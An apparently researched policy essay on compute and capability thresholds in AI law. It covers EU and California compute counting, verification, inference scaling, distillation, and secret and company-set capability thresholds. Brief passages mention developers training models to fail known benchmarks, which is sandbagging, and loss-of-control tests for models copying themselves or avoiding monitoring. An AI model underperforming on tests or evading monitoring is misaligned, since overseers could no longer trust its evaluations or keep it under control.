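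In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a scoring program rates the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make good attempts more likely. California's statute includes "reinforcement learning" without distinguishing the compute used for attempts from the compute used for adjustments. In the EU, compute used for adjustments counts as "directly contributing to parameter updates". Compute used for attempts seems to count too, because the developer generates them as training data. But the Commission excludes the training of "auxiliary model(s) such as value functions or reward models", which help with the scoring.

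When a model learns from its own attempts, generating the attempts can take far more compute than adjusting the model. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only about 10^11 to train on it, so counting only the training would leave out more than 99 per cent of the operations. Erben and colleagues would include the search, because the positions it produced were useful mainly for training that version of the program.

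Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. The EU recital lists "synthetic data generation", while California's statute doesn't mention it. The Commission counts the forward passes that produced any data not available to the public, "including discarded data". If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the operations used to generate all 100. A forward pass takes two operations per parameter and token. If the generating model is the same size as the new one, the developer uses 20 operations per parameter to generate the data for every token it keeps, and six to train on it.

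The Commission leaves the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data out of the count because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. A developer could therefore lower its count by publishing its synthetic data, although competitors could then use it. In California, a developer could argue that preparing data comes before "the original training run" and is not part of it.

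Developers also train models on other models' outputs, as in distillation, where a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. The Commission excludes "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation", but this exclusion doesn't mention the compute for running the teacher. Under the general rule, that compute seems to count, at least when the outputs are private. If a 405-billion-parameter teacher processes 15 trillion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter student, training the student takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and running the teacher takes 1.2 × 10^25, which alone exceeds the EU threshold. California's statute doesn't specifically address distillation, and "the original training run" most naturally means the student's. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists distillation, synthetic data and reward models among the uses of compute that existing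 measures miss.

For failed and discarded runs, the Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as compute used for exploratory research. It also excludes safety testing. California's phrase "the original training run" is singular, so it seems to leave out abandoned attempts. Erben and colleagues support leaving out discarded work because it resembles general research, whose lessons can help many later models. This excludes a large amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that companies use most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, including experiments and models they never release.

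If a training run crashes and the developer restarts from a copy of the model saved on day 60, the first 60 days contributed to the final parameters and should count. Any days of work lost in the crash did not contribute, but the hardware formula will include them unless the developer subtracts them.

A developer can also merge models by combining their parameters, often by averaging them. The Commission counts "the training compute used to train the combined model weights". California's statute doesn't mention merging, though a merger might be one of the "other material modifications". Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and makes two specialised versions, using another 1.5 × 10^24 on each. Each version totals 9.5 × 10^24, which is under the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once, so merging the two gives 1.1 × 10^25, just over the threshold.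 Adding the two totals would count the base twice and give 1.9 × 10^25.

The remaining dispute is about how to count operations at different numerical precisions. Chips can work with 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and each halving of the number of bits typically doubles their speed. The Commission wants all operations "counted equally, independently of floating-point precision". A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers therefore has to use the chip's 8-bit peak for *H*, because using the 16-bit peak would halve the calculated total.

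California counts "integer or floating-point operations", but the EU Act refers only to "floating point operations". Read literally, the EU wording might not cover a training run that used integer arithmetic. Heim and Koessler advised the EU to write just "operations". Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 could fall as low as 0.16 for models that store each parameter in about one bit and replace most multiplications with additions. But they get that figure by dividing 6 by the energy saved, and neither law measures energy. The additions still count as operations, and Erben and colleagues themselves recommend counting the operations a model actually performs.

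### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under EU rules, a company that modifies another company's model may become the provider of a new model, with duties of its own. The European Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than "a third of the training compute of the original model".

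The 70-billion-parameter model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the one-third threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that retrains all the parameters reaches it at 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original 15 trillion. A medical software company that trains the model on 200 billion tokens of clinical text uses 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1.3 per cent of the original compute, and does not become a provider. A company that trains it on 6 trillion tokens of text in other languages uses 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40 per cent, and takes on a provider's basic duties, but only for the modification. If the original model had posed systemic risk, this company would also have to notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties.

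If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. This can be much stricter. Without a known or estimated figure for the original, the medical company's threshold would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 2.1 × 10^24, and the 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP it used would make it a provider. Original developers could prevent this problem for their customers by publishing their compute totals.

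The test can also miss modified models whose total training compute exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. If a company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to another developer's model of 9 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the modification used only 22 per cent of the original model's compute, less than the one third set by the indicative test, so the company isn't a provider under that test, and the original developer didn't do the additional training. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, since the test is only a guide. The Commission expects few modifications to reach one third at present.

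The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of data takes more compute on a larger model. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed figure instead. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That is 30 per cent of the compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations but only 3 per cent for one trained with 10^27, so proportionally smaller modifications would have met the test as models grew. The current Californian statute has no separate threshold for modifiers. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably isn't covered.

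### One model on both sides of 10^26

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 32 trillion tokens. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates 25 trillion tokens of attempts and is trained on the best 2.5 trillion.

| Work | Calculation | Updates only | Updates and attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 6 × 400 billion × 32 trillion | 7.7 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^25 |
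| Training on selected attempts | 6 × 400 billion × 2.5 trillion | 0.6 × 10^25 | 0.6 × 10^25 |
| Generating all attempts | 2 × 400 billion × 25 trillion | not counted | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Total | | 8.3 × 10^25 | 1.03 × 10^26 |

Under California's law, the developer could defend the lower total by arguing that a model is "trained" only when its parameters change. The state could reply that the statute includes computing for reinforcement learning, which requires attempts. The state's reading fits the wording better, but the statute doesn't settle the point. If the lower total is right, this model doesn't make the company a frontier developer, and the company owes no transparency report. The choice of method could matter just as much, since a hardware estimate 1.4 times the lower total would be 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

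The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says in its *Issue Brief* that one purpose of compute thresholds is to apply safety measures consistently and objectively. Regulators could get closer to this by asking developers to report each row of the table separately. Enforcement officials would add up the rows that the law includes, while analysts could add up the same rows every year, even if the legal definition changed. A single return could then be used for both broad and narrow definitions. This would add little work for developers, who have to calculate most of the rows anyway.

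### Who can check the figure

The developer has the best evidence of how many operations were used in training, because its logs record how many tokens the model processed, which chips ran each job and how fast they worked. Governments have mostly relied on the developer's own figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU AI Act, the 2023 US executive order and the UK's voluntary approach, and found that none had an independent technical way to verify reported compute.

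An inspector with access to the logs can compare the results of the two formulas. If the parameter formula gives 8 × 10^25 operations and the chip records give 1.6 × 10^26, the developer has to explain the difference. Failed runs or safety tests may account for it, but the developer should be able to identify those jobs. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both estimates partly for this reason. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, and protecting employees who report that a developer's figures are false.

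A cloud company that rents out the chips has its own billing records, which give the type of chip and the number of chip-hours and so supply *N*, *L* and *H*. The company may not know exactly how close to peak speed the chips ran or what each job was for, but its records can still settle cases that are far from a threshold. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips running at full speed for 90 days would perform 7.8 × 10^25 operations, so that run could not have reached 10^26. It would have stayed under 10^25 only if the chips had averaged less than 13 per cent of their peak speed, which would be implausibly slow if they spent the whole period training.

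Cloud companies could also use software to identify training jobs from their patterns of power and network use. Ansari reports that such software has reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Billing records don't cover developers that own their data centres, and no single cloud company sees the total when a developer splits its training among several.

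Chips could eventually count the operations they perform. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but they are designed for finding faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take between eighteen months and four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. It would record only the total number of operations, so someone would still have to separate those used in training from those used in testing, failed runs and ordinary use.

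Outsiders can estimate training compute without the developer's cooperation. Epoch AI uses the developer's published total when there is one, and otherwise estimates it from hardware details or by counting the operations. The error depends on how much the developer has disclosed. Suppose an outsider believes that a company used 40,000 to 60,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 70 to 110 days at 30 to 45 per cent of peak. The low figures give a total of 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the high ones give 2.6 × 10^26, about three and a half times as much. Because the range starts below 10^26, California's attorney general couldn't use it to prove that the company had passed that threshold.

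## How well training compute tracks capability and risk

Even with an exact count of the operations used in training, a regulator could not determine a model's capability or risk from that number alone. Models trained with the same number of operations can differ in what they can do, and equally capable models can differ in how much harm they are likely to cause. Supporters of compute thresholds accept this, but argue that compute is still the best way to pick out models for a closer look. Critics think the link between compute and risk is too loose, and changes too quickly, for a law to rely on it.

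### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make largely the same case as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. They value compute because it is linked to capability, developers can estimate it early, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also leaves out universities and start-ups. Outside estimates of the cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra range from $70 million to $290 million, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost "much more" than $100 million to develop.

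Compute is also hard to manipulate. If a law used a benchmark score as its threshold, a developer could train its model to do badly on that benchmark while keeping its other abilities. A developer that cuts training compute to stay under a compute threshold gets a worse model unless it also improves its methods.

The evidence that compute tracks capability starts with loss, the prediction error that scaling laws describe. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give a widely used formula for it:

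L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit the other constants to past training runs. Both fractions shrink as the developer adds parameters and data, so loss falls towards *E* by smaller and smaller amounts.

Regulators care about abilities, though, and researchers often use an S-shaped curve to convert loss into accuracy on a task. A small drop in loss changes the score a lot on the steep part of the curve but barely changes it on the flat parts. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, although performance on some of these tasks improved again when developers scaled up further.

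Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, all imperfectly. They don't quantify these correlations. If each were 0.8 (where 1 is a perfect correlation), the relationships were linear, and each quantity depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Much of the rest depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

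They would base a company's duties on how well compute indicates risk. Compute can trigger a notification, an evaluation or a risk assessment, and a few precautions that the company can drop if tests show they are unnecessary. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. The authorities can use the number of users to decide which platforms to examine, even though it doesn't show that a platform is harmful.

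*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) draws the same distinction, arguing that compute should not set the conditions for allowing a risky activity. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the related point that requiring a developer to register a harmless model does little damage, but banning its deployment requires carefully weighing the drawbacks against the benefits.

### Hooker's objection and the lawyers' objection

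In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) examines whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute. She concludes that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that thresholds as governments had written them would probably not reduce risk.

Hooker cites the 2023 US order as part of her evidence. No model in use at the time met its threshold, so the order did little about harms from existing systems and relied on the belief that larger models would bring new dangers. She also thinks governments overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

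Supporters of compute thresholds agree that abilities can appear unexpectedly, but they see this as a good reason for an authority to examine the largest models first. Hooker's argument makes it hard to claim that danger begins at 10^26 operations and not at 3 × 10^25, so it defeats compute as a measure of risk. An authority can still use compute as a filter, because starting with the largest models doesn't require assuming where danger begins.

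Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks this role and describes the existing rules inaccurately. Their reply is convincing for duties to report and test, but weaker for the EU's duties to reduce systemic risks and secure the model, which apply once a model is classified as posing systemic risk. They admit that these duties may appear to go further than compute can justify. They would like the detailed requirements to depend on evaluations, and point out that a provider can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute.

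The two sides are closer on policy than this exchange suggests. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, the AI developer where Hooker worked, draws on her essay and suggests thresholds that change over time, clearer methods of counting compute, and other measures that could replace it or be used alongside it.

In *Beyond FLOPs*, published in the digest of Harvard's technology law journal, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticise compute thresholds from the point of view of lawyers who advise companies. They object that compute is only one input, and that data quality, training method and model design matter too. They still want a clear test, because a list of qualitative factors would leave developers unsure whether the law covered them.

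Most of their evidence consists of designs that need less arithmetic, such as mixture-of-experts models. Another example, Google DeepMind's Griffin, performed about as well as transformers, the standard design for language models, after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. If the same saving held for a very large model with the same number of parameters, a training run of 10^26 operations would shrink to about 1.7 × 10^25, which is far below California's threshold but above the EU's.

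Heim and Koessler respond that changes in design have historically mattered much less than changes in compute, and they expect the relationship to weaken gradually. A few efficient designs can't show whether it will weaken gradually, because that depends on how quickly savings in compute add up across the industry.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that a developer might stop training just below the threshold and release a model with more errors and biases than it would otherwise have had. Heim and Koessler argue that less compute means less capability and therefore less risk. Both can be right, because an undertrained model is less useful to an attacker but more likely to give a patient bad advice. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that people rely on models more as the models make fewer mistakes, and that no data show which effect is larger. Few companies would release a worse model to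 avoid filling in a short form, so the worry about incentives is a much stronger objection to a threshold that triggers expensive duties than to one used as a filter.

The two lawyers correctly add that compute doesn't address bias or misuse, but its supporters don't propose using it for either. Heim and Koessler would regulate bias in hiring or education through rules on those uses, and would apply copyright and privacy duties to general-purpose models of every size.

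### The falling compute needed for a given ability

Algorithmic efficiency keeps improving as researchers find better model designs and training methods, so developers need less compute to reach the same performance. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give a range of twofold to sixfold a year.

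If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, matching a model trained today with 10^26 operations will take 10^26 / *g*^*t* operations after *t* years. The requirement reaches 10^25 when *g*^*t* = 10, which takes 1 / log10(*g*) years.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Years until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
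| 2-fold | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 |
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 |

The last column also shows how long California's threshold would keep covering models as capable as one that takes 10^27 operations to train today. That is more than three years at the slowest rate and about fifteen months at the fastest.

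The estimates vary so much partly because few researchers have studied the question and partly because the answer depends on how they measure performance. Loss is easy to measure but doesn't show whether a model can break into a computer. A hacking benchmark tests that ability more directly, but scores on it can jump suddenly. The studies behind the twofold-to-sixfold range date from 2020 and 2024, before developers widely adopted models that reason at length.

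Methods applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, also make models more capable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that current methods improve a model as much as using 5 to 30 times as much training compute would. With a tenfold gain, a model trained with 10^25 operations would perform like an unimproved model trained with 10^26.

However, the owner of the larger model can use the same methods, and Heim and Koessler report that some of them work better on larger models. They therefore expect the ranking of models by compute to change much less than the capabilities associated with a given amount of compute. To allow for later improvements, they suggest a safety buffer of about a factor of ten, so an authority worried about models at 10^26 would set its threshold at 10^25.

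Falling prices weaken the argument about small developers too. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that, for machine learning chips, the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If efficiency also triples each year, developers will need about a tenth as much compute after 2.1 years to achieve the same capabilities. Capabilities that require $70 million of compute today would then require about $3.5 million, which many more companies could afford. A compute threshold would still spare those companies paperwork, but it would no longer be safe to assume they couldn't build a dangerous model.

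Supporters mainly reply that the leading developers benefit from the same improvements while also using more compute. If a developer increases its compute fourfold in a year and its methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is twelvefold. According to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That claim dates from when GPT-4 was current, and the lack of published figures makes it hard to test for the leading closed models of 2026.

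Heim and Koessler also argue that an ability may become less dangerous by the time it is cheap. If software companies have spent two years using AI to find and fix their own security flaws, a cheap hacking model will find fewer left to exploit. The argument is less reassuring where defences take many years to build, as defences against new diseases may.

Even as training becomes more efficient, a threshold near the top of the range of training compute can still identify the models most likely to have new abilities. But a fixed threshold can't keep identifying every model with a known dangerous ability. At the published rates of efficiency improvement, it could start missing many of them within one to three years. This can happen even if the threshold covers more models every year, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts it will.

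One possible correction is effective compute, which multiplies the operations actually used by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 operations two years from now. With today as the reference date, its effective compute would be 4 × 10^25 if efficiency doubled each year, but 3.6 × 10^26 if it rose sixfold each year. These figures fall on opposite sides of a 10^26 threshold, so the outcome of a court case could depend on which study of efficiency the judge accepted. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators not use the measure yet, because researchers haven't agreed on which performance test to use or when to apply it.

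### Longer reasoning after training

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more inference compute, the operations a trained model performs to respond. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 2 × 10^16. If it does this 100 times and submits the best result, it uses about 2 × 10^18, or 10,000 times as much as the short answer, while its training compute stays the same.

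Ellis-Mohr and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple formula. If a model has a probability *r* of completing a skill at each reasoning step, its probability of completing it within *t* steps is:

S = 1 − (1 − r)^t

With a 5 per cent chance of success per step, the model succeeds 64 per cent of the time within 20 steps and 92 per cent of the time within 50. If that chance is zero because the model never learned the skill, more steps don't help, so training still limits what reasoning can achieve.

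The gain from extra inference compute also depends on whether anyone can recognise a correct answer. Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions many times, and is right 60 per cent of the time on one and 40 per cent on the other. If it submits its most common answer, it will almost always be right on the first question and wrong on the second, so its average score stays at 50 per cent however many times it tries. If a reliable checker can pick out a correct answer, the model will succeed on each question more than 99 per cent of the time with ten tries. Extra compute should therefore be especially useful for tasks like programming, where a computer can often test the result.

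Ellis-Mohr and colleagues compared their theory with published results for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on a school mathematics competition. Each tenfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. They chose plausible round numbers for the theory's parameters rather than fitting them closely to the results, so the comparison supports the general shape of the relationship more than any exact rate.

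*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes inference scaling as a threat to the whole approach of using training compute thresholds. It gives the example of OpenAI's deep research system, which might outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 operations while staying below that threshold itself. The main limit on inference scaling is that many methods plateau, after which more inference compute doesn't improve performance.

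The EU and US rules don't count inference compute, and Ansari found in a September 2026 paper on inference that the UK's non-binding code attaches no duty to it either. He suggests, using illustrative rather than measured figures, that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. If those figures were typical, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute in California's threshold could have the abilities the threshold was meant to catch.

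Ansari also points to agent software, which gives a model tools and memory, and to compression, which lets a capable model run on a home computer. He still considers training thresholds a useful first screen, but wants controls on how people run models. Of the twenty controls he reviewed, fifteen build on technology that a major commercial provider already uses. None was adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself.

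Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose adding inference to the measure:

C = a log(training compute) + b log(inference compute)

The weights *a* and *b* set how far more inference compute can make up for less training compute. If *a* is 1, *b* is 0.5 and the logarithms are to base 10, a model trained with 10^26 operations that uses 10^14 per answer scores 26 + 7 = 33. A model trained with 10^25 that uses 10^16 per answer scores 25 + 8, which is also 33. Under these weights, a hundredfold increase in inference compute makes up for a tenfold cut in training compute.

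The formula, which its proposers call imperfect, would be hard to turn into a law. Users can often choose how long a model reasons, so the same model would have many scores, and the developer wouldn't know the highest one before release. The right weights also vary from task to task. And the score keeps rising with the compute used to answer, without leveling off. A tiny model trained with 10^20 operations would score 33 if someone used 10^26 operations on a single answer, even if it had never learned the necessary skills.

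*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a simpler fix. The law would cover models pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their developers trained them to benefit from long reasoning. Developers would know in advance whether they planned such training, and so which threshold applied. But nearly all the leading companies now offer reasoning models, so the lower threshold might become the only one that matters for general models.

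Supporters of training thresholds can reply that long reasoning also helps the largest models, and that evaluators should use it when they test models above the threshold. Cost also limits the risk somewhat, since a company with millions of users can't afford to spend 10,000 times as much on every question, though an attacker with a single target might. Because capability also depends on inference compute, training compute alone clearly can't measure what a system can do. A training threshold will also miss some capable models below it, and how many depends on how long models can reason before the gains level off.

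### Distillation

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that distillation can give a student model powerful abilities with a fraction of the compute, because the student learns from a teacher model that has already been trained. Student models are often small enough to run on private hardware, where no cloud company can see who is using them.

When a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one, the larger model probably crossed the compute threshold. The authority would then learn about the most advanced abilities before they spread to smaller models, so the threshold would still provide early warning. It helps less with enforcement, because the smaller model may belong to another company and lack the larger model's safeguards, and the authority might not know that it exists.

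A law can also cover a model because of its origins. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models distilled from other covered models, and an Arizona bill used the same approach. Such a clause covers distilled models that a test based on training compute alone would miss, but an authority has to prove where the training data came from. This is easier when the same developer owns both models than when an outsider has collected the original model's answers over the internet.

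A simple compute threshold therefore fails as a filter for distilled models, though it is still useful for the larger models they are distilled from. A rule could cover both by requiring developers of models above the threshold to report which smaller models they have distilled from them.

### Narrow models with serious risks

Some models are dangerous because of what they specialise in, even if they use relatively little compute. Researchers once reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, so that it searched for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the tool produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. It needed far less compute than a large language model, though the candidates were only computer designs and making a real substance would have required further work.

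When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models could be dangerous. Governments have disagreed about how low to set the threshold for biological models, though a lower one seems an obvious answer to this danger. The 2023 US order set it at 10^23 operations, while a US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI used 10^24 for its ban on certain transactions, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn.

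Heim and Koessler aren't sure that any compute threshold makes sense for specialised biological tools. These tools generally take about a hundred times less compute to train than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them could cover many laboratories. Data quality also matters more to their abilities, and there is little research on whether they follow scaling laws. Compute thresholds may suit language models with a focus on biology better, though the evidence for those is also limited.

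Both of these thresholds apply only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, which causes a further problem. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and a fifth of its data is biological. The 2023 order would not have covered this model, because it is under the general threshold of 10^26 and most of its data isn't biological. Yet the biological share of the training would have taken about 10^25 operations, a hundred times the order's biological threshold. An authority would also find it difficult to check how much of the data was biological.

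Supporters of compute thresholds largely concede this objection. They reply that other rules should cover specialised tools, while compute remains the filter for general-purpose models. That is a fair defence of a law like California's, which is about general-purpose models, but the other rules still have to be written. Those rules could identify a biological tool by what it is designed to do, whatever its training compute. Many of the developers would be university laboratories, so a short registration form would be easier to justify than the full assessment that a large AI company has to produce.

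## Thresholds based on what a model can do

A capability threshold applies to a model based on its test results. It can therefore cover a distilled model, a small biology tool or a model that reasons at length, even if the developer used little training compute. The drawback is that test results also depend on the tester, who chooses the tasks, the software around the model, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. Any of these choices can change whether a model meets the legal threshold.

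### Three kinds of capability threshold

A legislature could set the threshold as a score on a general benchmark, such as 80 per cent on a fixed set of mathematics or programming problems. These benchmarks are fairly cheap to run, and developers already publish many results. The EU's AI Act lists benchmark results among the criteria for designating a model. A benchmark score measures capability more directly than compute does, but capability is still only loosely related to risk. For example, a model can be excellent at school mathematics and still be no help to someone building a weapon.

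Tests for a specific danger measure abilities more directly related to the harm. In a cyber test, the model might have to break into a copy of a company's network. In a biological test, evaluators might compare how well beginners plan laboratory work with and without the model. Tests for loss of control look at whether a model can copy itself to another machine, avoid monitoring or do AI research without help. Such tests need specialists, some need secret knowledge, and they all miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

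A relative threshold compares a model with the best models of its time. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, they defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Read literally, this definition excludes a new model that only matches the best existing one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading companies, uses a broader definition that includes any general-purpose model or system at most a year behind the best current performance.

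Suppose the best model on an agreed test scored 50 in January 2026 and 70 in January 2027. In January 2027, the one-year definition includes every model that scores at least 50, so a model that scores 55 qualifies. In January 2028 the threshold rises to 70 and that model no longer qualifies, although it is just as capable as before. Dropping it makes sense for audits meant to find new dangers, which usually appear in the leading models first, but less sense for a duty to guard against a known danger, unless society's defences have improved in the meantime.

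To apply a relative definition, a developer needs its rivals' scores as well as its own. It may not be able to get those scores if unreleased models count. An authority could solve this by publishing the qualifying score every few months.

### The secret threshold in Executive Order 14409

Under President Trump's June 2026 order, a small group of national security officials builds the classified benchmark for one danger, cyberattacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. Models that meet it become "covered frontier models", a term the order does not publicly define.

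The government then asks a participating developer for up to 30 days of access to the model before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners get the model before other customers, which could let infrastructure companies find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. However, the order has no published criteria for choosing partners, so a power company that wanted early access could not tell whether it qualified.

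The agencies' deadline for the framework was 1 August 2026. On 13 October, Conner reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the administration still had not released it to the public. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, although the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Outsiders can't tell whether it works as a licensing system without seeing what happens to a developer that declines to take part.

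There are good security reasons for hiding the test itself. Attackers could learn from the tasks which methods American agencies worry about, and perhaps which software flaws the agencies know of. If the tasks became public, they would also end up in training data, and later models could score well by memorizing the answers. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to fail them.

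These reasons don't justify hiding every description of the threshold. The agency could announce, for example, that the threshold covers any model able to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and keep the test network secret. Without a description like this, a developer can't predict whether its model will qualify or argue that the agency got the decision wrong. The public also can't tell whether the agency treats all developers alike or has changed the threshold without announcing it.

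The Federation of American Scientists objects that when one official both sets and applies the standard, nobody outside can catch mistakes. It wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors because they already do secret work for the government and don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. An outside assessor would add time and cost, but the Federation considers this manageable because the centres already have the staff and secure buildings.

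That change would help with technical errors, but a developer would still have no public threshold to rely on and no appeal. This is tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but if Congress later added fines or a power to block models, a company could face a penalty under a rule it had never been able to read. A secret threshold is also useless for aggregate analysis unless the government at least publishes how many models it has tested and how many met the standard.

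### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

Several developers have set capability thresholds for their own models. OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework, a policy that ties certain abilities to safeguards. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. It reaches Critical if, given suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The framework requires safeguards before release for models at either level, and also during development for those at Critical.

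OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the then unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company decided on 1 September that the model had reached Critical, the first to do so. Two days later it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations. Only a small group of testers was to get the full cyber abilities, and the general version refuses advanced cyber requests.

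A law could adopt the approach in the August announcement. OpenAI tightened its controls when it could no longer show that Astra was below the threshold, without waiting for proof that it was above. Under such a law, a developer with weak tests would have to take precautions. If the law applied only after proof that a model was above the threshold, developers would have a reason to test less thoroughly.

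The case also shows how much freedom a company keeps. OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the tests, made the decision and chose the safeguards. Astra reached the highest level, which restricted its release but did not prevent it. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework, and another company's highest level may cover quite different abilities, so an analyst can't measure the industry's progress by counting the models that companies place at their top levels.

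California gives these private thresholds some legal force. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe its capability thresholds in its published framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it. But the developer still decides what to promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. He worries that companies will write one document for the law and actually follow another. A state could limit this by requiring the public framework to include every capability threshold the developer uses internally.

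### The proposals of 30 November 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to slow the development of the most advanced models without stopping it. His outline covers companies at or near the frontier of capability, so coverage depends first on how a company's models compare with the most capable ones. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would then test the models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security.

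Amodei's fifth principle is a capability threshold, which he prefers to a cap on computing power, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If a model passed a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety, the authority could stop its training or deployment. A qualified agency would set the levels, which Amodei does not specify. He suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

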